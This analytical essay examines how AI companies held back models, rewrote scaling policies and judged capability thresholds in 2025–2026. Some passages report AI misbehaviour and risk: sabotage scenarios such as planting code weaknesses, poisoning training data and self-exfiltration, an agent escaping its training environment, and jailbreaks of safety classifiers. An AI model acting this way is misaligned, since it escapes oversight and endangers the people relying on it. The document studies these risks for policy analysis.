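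OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and expected it might have to stagger the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company did not expect the government to approve each customer, or a limit of around 20 companies. The preview began on June 26. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its position as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. An executive order signed earlier in June had called for a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government early access, but officials had not yet worked out how it would operate.

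OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gave two different explanations for the limited release. The company wrote that it was acting at the government's request. It said such a process should not become the norm, but that it had agreed because this was the quickest way to a broad release. Further down, it presented a phased release as its own response to uncertainty. Sol, the strongest version, had found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox and some components of an attack, but had not built a complete attack without help. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below its Critical threshold, while warning that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model.

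The first account explains more of what happened. OpenAI had planned to make the model widely available, publicly objected to the restriction, and released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. A company that itself wanted to limit access would have had little reason to object. OpenAI can claim credit for the caution in its safeguards, which included more than 700,000 hours of computing on advanced chips to search for universal jailbreaks.

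GPT-5.6 also shows how soon after one company's hold another developer can report similar capabilities. Eighty days after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with it on one test of writing exploits while producing about a third as much text. Anthropic had predicted on June 2 that many other developers would have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards.

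### The holds side by side

The well-documented holds come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google said its framework had not yet required it to hold back a model. Developers that publish their weights, as several leading Chinese companies do, face the problem OpenAI had in July 2025 every time they release a model, because they cannot add a classifier afterwards. Companies can delay a model without announcing it, for safety or because the model is disappointing, so public cases probably understate how often developers wait. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, but this differed from the other cases because there was no finished model to withhold.

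Only the first three holds below were voluntary. The dates for Mythos Preview run from its announcement to the release of Fable 5.

| Model | Stated reason | Who decided | Who kept access | Length | Condition for release | What had changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude (2022–23) | Not speeding up AI progress | Anthropic | Staff, later trial partners | Most of a year | None announced | Public models had nearly caught up |
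| gpt-oss (2025) | More safety tests before an irreversible release | OpenAI | OpenAI | About three weeks | Finishing the tests | Retrained versions had scored below o3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | Anthropic | Staff and about 50 organisations, with about 150 more from June | Nine weeks | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | New classifiers sent risky requests to a weaker model |
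| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | National security, after a reported jailbreak | Commerce Department | No customers at first, then selected US organisations for Mythos 5 | 19 days for Fable 5 | None that Anthropic reported | A new classifier and promises of closer cooperation |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Security concerns while officials built a testing process | OpenAI, at the White House's request | About 20 approved companies at first | 13 days | No new concerns during further testing | Two more weeks of testing |

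## Did the same caution appear at later and costlier thresholds?

Most holds on finished models lasted weeks, and the first stricter safeguards were manageable. Anthropic and OpenAI built protections against biological misuse and then released their products. A company might take such steps because it is careful, or because it gives up little by doing so. The upper tiers of Anthropic's policy are a better test of which reason applied, since reaching them could have meant stopping work on new models.

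Anthropic never specified those tiers in detail. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, recalls that people generally took them to require protecting the model weights against state-backed programs, and perhaps making the models resistant to jailbreaks by such attackers. He names two thresholds that would have triggered these requirements. CBRN-4 was substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons program, and AI R&D-5 was a dramatic acceleration of AI development by AI itself. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross these thresholds within two years.

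Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such strong protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritising security over everything else so heavily that the effect would be similar. He pointed to a study in which the research organisation RAND concluded that the highest level of security it described was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

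### Why Anthropic placed Opus 4.5 and 4.6 below the threshold

Since March 2025 the policy had contained two levels for automated AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research work. Crossing this level triggered much lighter requirements than crossing AI R&D-5. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model that pursued goals of its own and explained how the company had reduced them.

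In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. In the same announcement, it wrote that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had given the same warning about Opus 4.5.

The judgement became subjective partly because the tests had become too easy. On LessWrong, wunan quoted a critic who complained that, according to an Anthropic system card, models were close to the maximum score on all of the company's AI research tests. The median answer from heavy users was that the model had doubled their productivity. The critic thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence against an imminent acceleration of AI research. Another commenter did not believe the productivity figures, because METR had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up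 their own work. If both are right, neither the tests nor the user opinions that Anthropic relied on instead could settle the question.

METR raised a similar problem when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR cited its own evidence that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like the one Anthropic had used. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely. The second objection also applies to the AI R&D-4 threshold. A model that did nine-tenths of a junior researcher's job would fall below the threshold but could still speed up research a great deal.

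### What the sabotage risk reports added

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Such a report estimates the danger that a model with wide access to a company's systems will misuse that access, for example by altering the results of safety research. METR reviewed the first report, a 2025 pilot, and received the full text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its ASL-4 autonomy threshold.

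Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, continues this work under the rewritten policy. Anthropic estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful, then how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. It applies this method to six ways the model could cause harm, including planting hidden weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models, and copying itself out of the company's systems.

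Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had previously been reassured when a new model closely resembled predecessors that had shown no dangerous goals, but it gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was larger than before. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. For example, its checks had not caught every faulty training task before the model trained on it. Anthropic considered the errors tolerable for this model but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. A company that wanted only to reassure the public would have had little reason to publish these errors.

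The reports are a form of precautionary escalation. Anthropic said the models had not crossed AI R&D-4, but it did much of the work that crossing it would have required. Anthropic also avoided an escalation by determining that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. In May 2025, it applied the stricter tier to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had passed the weapons threshold. In February 2026, it again reported serious difficulty in ruling a threshold out, but this time it decided that the model was below the line.

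This made little practical difference at AI R&D-4, because Anthropic wrote the reports anyway. At AI R&D-5, the same kind of judgement would have determined whether the company had to slow down or stop.

### Pressure to find models below the line

Karnofsky has said that when assessing models under those rules, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that they lacked the abilities covered by the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds, or that the safeguards were on track. In his view, declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic and would have done the public little visible good. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

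The pressure was probably real, since an insider's account of it embarrasses the company, though Karnofsky did have a reason to mention it because it supported his case for replacing the old policy. His assurance about the results is harder to rely on. People under pressure have trouble judging whether it has affected them, and the NASA engineers Vaughan studied also found each of their decisions reasonable. When the evidence is ambiguous, a company can choose the less burdensome answer every time without ever making an unreasonable decision.

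Karnofsky thinks the evidence will stay ambiguous for a long time. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. Opus 4 was still in this zone nine months after its release. The old policy would have required Anthropic to stop on entering the zone at a higher threshold, when few outsiders would have seen a reason for it. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused alone at that point would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that its rivals would gain investors and recruits.

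A critic can accept this description and draw the opposite conclusion. Precaution is only needed while a danger is uncertain, because once everyone agrees that it is real, acting on it is no longer precautionary. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 under this kind of uncertainty. The most obvious difference at the next tier was that the standard was more burdensome to meet, and two weeks after its decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause.

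Classifiers also differ from a pause in that they make Claude harder to misuse whatever other companies do, whereas the benefit of a pause depends on whether rivals slow down too. A company could therefore sincerely favour classifiers and oppose a pause. If that was Anthropic's view, the ASL-3 episode gave outsiders little evidence of how the company would behave when caution required it to fall behind.

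### Was AI doubling the pace of research at Anthropic?

The rewritten policy had a new threshold for automated research, which a model would meet if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". On April 2, 2026, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling the productivity of researchers. It described the change as minor.

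Five days later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. The model might already have crossed the threshold under the interpretation Anthropic had just ruled out. The interpretation it kept fits the original wording better, and the staff estimates may have been far too high. Even so, the clarification ruled out the interpretation under which Anthropic's own figures looked worst.

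*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version of the threshold that took effect in July. A model meets it if Anthropic observes or expects capability gains at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if automated research is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. It was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more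 informative.

In 2025 Anthropic decided that Opus 4's result in the weapons trial, about 10% below the limit, was too close to rule the danger out. In 2026 one of its indicators for the research threshold was within 2% of the limit, and the company told the public that it was below. The rules had changed in between, and the two results measure very different things. But under the burden of proof it accepted for Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to treat the research threshold as crossed.

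METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar view of the models Anthropic had on July 15. It agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also studied the acceleration directly, using internal data and staff interviews. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see its unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic stated in its IPO filing that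 it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The evidence does not settle which of them is right. The range extends well below two, and the estimate covers well-specified tasks, which may be easier to speed up than the rest of AI research. Outsiders also cannot examine most of the evidence that the evaluators considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it had far more access than an outside evaluator would normally get.

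Karnofsky argued for the rewrite partly because he expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest in its risk reports once a bad result no longer forced it to pause. The private August report supports him, because Anthropic wrote down its doubts and showed them to METR, but the public version supports him less, because Anthropic stated the reassuring answer more firmly there.

### The six-week delay in training

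On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and stronger security for its weights than it had at the time. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

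Anthropic's slowdown is the best evidence that its caution extends to decisions where it has more to lose. In February Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of a policy like Anthropic's. Nine months later Anthropic did slow down, though it presented this as a new decision, not a requirement of its policy. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

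The delay is still small compared with what the old policy might have required. Karnofsky thought that achieving state-proof security could require a pause of years, and Anthropic has not claimed that it will have such security in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeats that he considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym, questioned how much Anthropic was giving up. One asked whether it had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose the announcement if it were a cover for racing ahead. A third thought Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers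 from capabilities to safety, but noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems. If so, the pause shortened Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues more generally that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, and that circumstances outsiders cannot see may constrain its choices.

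Amodei also announced an experimental rule for AI-assisted research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. In February, Anthropic had checked Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving it to staff. The longer wait is a real improvement, and it applies to the danger that the AI research threshold covers. Amodei calls the rule a small first step towards a speed limit.

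### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind handled their highest levels

OpenAI has gone further than Anthropic in one respect, by declaring that a model, GPT-6 Astra, reached OpenAI's highest threshold. It also took precautions before it was sure the model had reached that threshold. A company determined to avoid such a declaration could have argued about the tests for longer.

But the label burdened OpenAI less than an equivalent finding might have burdened Anthropic under its old policy. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what those are. People inside Anthropic believed that their next tier required security that could keep out state attackers.

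The two companies' decisions fit Karnofsky's account of the incentives. OpenAI reported crossing a threshold when it could bear the consequences, and Anthropic found its models below thresholds whose consequences it thought it could not bear. But this is weak support, because the decisions concerned different subjects. Astra had built working attacks on real software, which is much clearer evidence than anyone has about the speed of research.

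OpenAI also reported pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped the closed environment in which it was training. As with the break-in at Hugging Face, the danger was already evident, so the pause was mainly a reaction. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

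OpenAI's position on AI self-improvement has changed since ChatGPT agent, which it found differed little from earlier models in AI research. After developing Astra, OpenAI pointed to "early evidence of AI-driven research acceleration" and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI has openly acknowledged the risk, but calling for shared standards does not commit it to anything if its rivals refuse.

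Google DeepMind's record offers little evidence either way. As of mid-2026 it maintained that no model had reached one of its critical levels, so it had not yet had to act on its promise to hold back an unprotected model at that level. Its alert thresholds help with early warning but don't show what Google would do at a level where it had to stop.

### Proposals for limits that all companies would share

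In late November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models' capability, and that each commit not to pass a limit until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on November 30. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that each further step depend on proof of sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026) quotes both principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules must be shared so that careful companies are not left behind.

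They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Lower scores are better, and researchers often express the same quantity as "pretraining loss". Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

None of this is in force. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal that comes with data, but Downes is right that no such limit binds OpenAI today.

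Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback to solve problems and write code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures from Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

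| Comparison of OpenAI models | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so evade the limit while giving up almost nothing. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

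Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models* suggests how much the first objection matters. Among open-weight models with similar perplexity, capabilities still improved about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to look for improvements elsewhere. Halving the speed would still be a far larger slowdown than any company has adopted alone.

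Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers the limits are meant to prevent. But Anthropic put the speed-up just below two in August, and METR could only place it between about 1.3 and 3, so a limit based on it would depend on the kind of judgement Anthropic had already found too subjective.

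## What did the same companies loosen over the same period?

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the companies that took these precautions also loosened their rules, sometimes in the same month. They weakened safeguards already in force, withdrew promises about future models, and reduced testing or disclosure. Weakening a safeguard immediately makes current models easier to misuse or steal, while withdrawing a promise has no effect until the promise would have applied. Anthropic did the largest loosening, which was to withdraw a promise.

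### How Anthropic removed its pause commitment

A pause commitment is a developer's promise to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fall behind their capabilities. Anthropic opened its May 2025 policy with a promise not to train or release any model that could do catastrophic damage until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, contains no such general promise.

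Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in only two situations, and both depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or will imminently have a model that meets its threshold for automated AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will wait until its own protections match theirs.

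Neither commitment is likely to apply often. One depends on a clear lead, which is hard to establish because, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

The rewrite also changed what Anthropic requires of itself at each level of danger:

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
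|---|---|---|
| Help for novices making chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Help for stronger teams making such weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, never fully defined | Protections as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| Security against state-level theft of the weights | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, with a written safety case due at the lower one | One threshold, close to the old higher one |
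| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Cyber operations | Under assessment | Not mentioned |

GovAI noted that Anthropic gave no explanation in the policy for dropping the last two subjects. The timing was awkward because Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day version 3.0 took effect, and six weeks later the company withheld the model from the public over its skill at cyberattacks.

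Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The evidence about whether a model had passed a threshold was often too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, in what the company called an "anti-regulatory political climate". And it might be impossible for one company to meet the requirements at the higher levels alone. Anthropic considered defining those requirements to be easy to meet, so that it could technically keep its promise, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

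These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. Society faces the total risk from all developers, so if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the world may become less safe. The careful company also can no longer do research on the most advanced models. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that "this situation has not yet arisen" and said it was preparing for it because it looked likely.

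Amodei has since made a much looser promise. In his November essay, he wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders could at least partly check the old commitment, which depended on whether particular safeguards were in place, but they have no way to check what the company's leaders believe.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

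GovAI found that Anthropic lowered its commitment to stronger future safeguards in the rewrite but did not lower any existing ones. The ASL-3 classifiers, access controls and security measures all stayed. This is correct about version 3.0, but Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard nine months earlier, in version 2.2.

GovAI also pointed out that the pause commitment had never been absolute. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception. If another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

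Some critics reply that the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests, and GovAI partly agrees. The promise was in the first sentence and the exception was in a footnote. Many people took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

The exception does not fully excuse the rewrite either. To use it, Anthropic would have had to identify a rival without equivalent safeguards. Instead, it removed the commitment before the exception's conditions had been met. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short, but now it starts with weaker ones and raises them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, the new rule therefore favours continuing development, where the old one favoured caution.

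GovAI's finding is compatible with the accusation of a broken promise, because the finding concerns the safeguards on existing models and the accusation concerns future models. GovAI was at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive after studying it more closely. It had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, so it thought little had been lost. A reader who had believed the promise would reasonably think much more had been lost.

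GovAI still worried that a written report admitting high risk would not signal serious danger as credibly as a real pause. It also worried that companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own. And it thought that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more of this. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November Amodei proposed legislation that would include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and limits on how fast companies may use AI to build better AI.

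### What Anthropic added, and what it changed afterwards

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with two kinds of document. One is a risk report, due every three to six months, in which the company assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff can use, and explains why it has decided to continue. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is mandatory only when the report covers a model that meets the research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version.

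The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and does not treat them as hard commitments. It says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

Anthropic's early record on these goals is good. By April 2026 it had started its planned research projects on unconventional forms of security and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones. In October it completed a harder goal almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic built an automated system and compared its results with those of bounties run on the biological weapons classifiers from April to September.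 Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, but it had said in advance that it was only moderately confident of success.

Anthropic then revised the policy four times in just over four months. The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still in force in December. The revisions went in both directions:

| Version | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
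| 3.1 (April 2) | No new duty, but states that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it | The research threshold counts only a doubled rate of progress, not doubled productivity |
| 3.2 (April 29) | The Trust can request outside reviews, approve reviewers and receive regular briefings | None |
| 3.3 (May 26) | The threshold for novel weapons covers harm on the scale of COVID-19, instead of only far greater harm | A model must be able to replace scarce experts, instead of only helping significantly |
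| 3.4 (July 8) | Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a public risk report | Complete reports go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

The change to the weapons threshold shows how hard it can be to classify a revision as tightening or loosening. A model that helped a well-funded team a great deal, but could not replace one of the few hundred leading specialists, might have met the old definition but would not meet the new one. A model that could replace such a specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would meet the new definition, but might not have met the old one. Nobody outside the company can say which kind of model is more likely to come first.

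Version 3.4 also narrowed the research threshold again. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed down, leaving the overall pace the same. Its reason was that the trend might continue without accelerating. This fits Anthropic's aim of catching the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also means that AI could account for much of the company's progress without crossing the threshold.

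Anthropic also made a smaller change to the internal review of its risk reports. In version 3.0, it promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each report. By July, it promised only to seek comprehensive internal feedback.

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company is heading.

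The new threshold succeeds AI R&D-5, whose security requirements Karnofsky thought might force a pause of years. Anthropic declared that it had met the new threshold less than nine months after dropping those requirements. That declaration is the closest thing to a test of what the February rewrite changed. Twenty days later, Anthropic announced its delay in pretraining. Nolan reported that it had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

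The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had reworded the threshold twice since February, and the old policy was based on what a model could do, while the November finding is based on expectations. Anthropic might also never have made the declaration under the old rules. The filing is good evidence for Karnofsky's prediction that the company would be more candid once a bad result no longer forced it to stop. It is equally good evidence for the critics' main point that the admission now obliges Anthropic to do much less.

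### Promises at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI replaced its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023. The new version, which it later applied to ChatGPT agent, allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Before it uses the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause is therefore more demanding than simple permission to copy the least careful company. But OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions, and the clause makes every promise in the framework depend partly on what other companies do.

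In the same rewrite, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. Under the 2023 framework, it tested whether models could change people's beliefs, alongside their abilities in cyberattack, weapons and autonomous action, and used the results to help decide whether it could release a model. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other rules, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. There is a case for this, because the new framework covers only what OpenAI defines as severe harm, and it is hard to say when a persuasive model would cause it. But usage rules apply only after a model is available, and a dangerous result on persuasion no longer stops a release under the framework.

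A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judged that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause, and that Google had "effectively voided" those in earlier versions of its framework. Helen King gave an assurance that Google would not launch an unprotected model at a critical level, but this does not rule out developing such a model or using it inside the company.

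The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed framework and strong analysis of how its models might cause harm, and its overall grade rose. But they also found that Meta had backed away from its commitment to pausing, narrowed the range of risks it covers, and not disclosed its thresholds. Its board has no specified power over model releases.

### Safeguards already in force

The clearest case of a company loosening a safeguard in force is Anthropic's change to its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex without the full protections for internal use is a disputed case, because OpenAI says its framework never required them.

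Companies also relaxed their rules on military use. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans between 2024 and 2026 and began seeking defence partnerships. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. Whether this counts as lower safety depends partly on one's view of military work. Rules on military use also differ from the capability thresholds in a safety framework, because they concern the company's choice of customers and the danger does not depend on how capable the model is. But the change affected systems already in use and removed prohibitions that the companies had presented as part of behaving responsibly.

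### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some now had only days, and some expected less than a week with o3. Former staff complained that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster and that the tested and released versions were essentially the same. METR, which had about three weeks with o3, said it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time and with simple tools.

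Automation can save time on tests with thousands of questions. It helps less when skilled people probe a model for unexpected abilities, which is the work the testers said they had lost.

The 2025 framework also reduced what OpenAI had to test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that it no longer required the company to evaluate fine-tuned versions of its models (versions trained further for a particular purpose) unless it planned to release their weights. OpenAI did not include this in its list of changes. These tests matter because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the original model does not show. The narrower rule still required some testing of this kind for open-weight models, and OpenAI ran a demanding test when it prepared its own that summer.

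Later evidence about OpenAI is more favorable. The company let the UK AI Security Institute attack ChatGPT agent in four rounds of testing, and a year later the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, praising the breadth of its evaluations and its work with outside testers. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after the company had been using it broadly in-house.

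The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to keep up with what its models could do, and OpenAI extended that monitoring only afterwards. This was a different kind of weakness, because OpenAI had not relaxed a rule beforehand.

The reviewers also found that none of the nine companies they studied had run a trial with human participants to measure how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm. Anthropic had run one for Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI had tested novices with ChatGPT agent. Such trials are slow, which explains the gap, but their absence still matters because they were among the few tests that could show a danger was real.

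In version 3.0, Anthropic also dropped the fixed triggers for comprehensive testing. It relies instead on the schedule for risk reports and on analyses of significantly more capable models.

More important for precaution, Anthropic reversed the burden of proof for automated research. Previously, it had to assume that a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Under version 3.0, a model crosses the threshold when Anthropic determines that it could double the pace of progress. Doubt about Opus 4 led to stricter safeguards in 2025, but the same degree of doubt about a model's effect on AI research would not by itself require any action now.

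### Late and missing documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25, 2025, but did not publish its model card, a summary of what the developer tested and found, until about three weeks later. The first version of the card was short and included little about dangerous capabilities. Google defended the delay by saying that it publishes model cards when a model becomes generally available, but anyone could already use the experimental version.

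That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. A similar dispute arose in February 2026 over Gemini 3 Deep Think, which outsiders thought needed its own evaluations. Google again said that existing evaluations covered it.

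OpenAI also had lapses. It released its research tool, deep research, about three weeks before publishing the tool's system card in February 2025. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. If that was right, the exemption was defensible, but it let OpenAI decide which models were important enough to report on.

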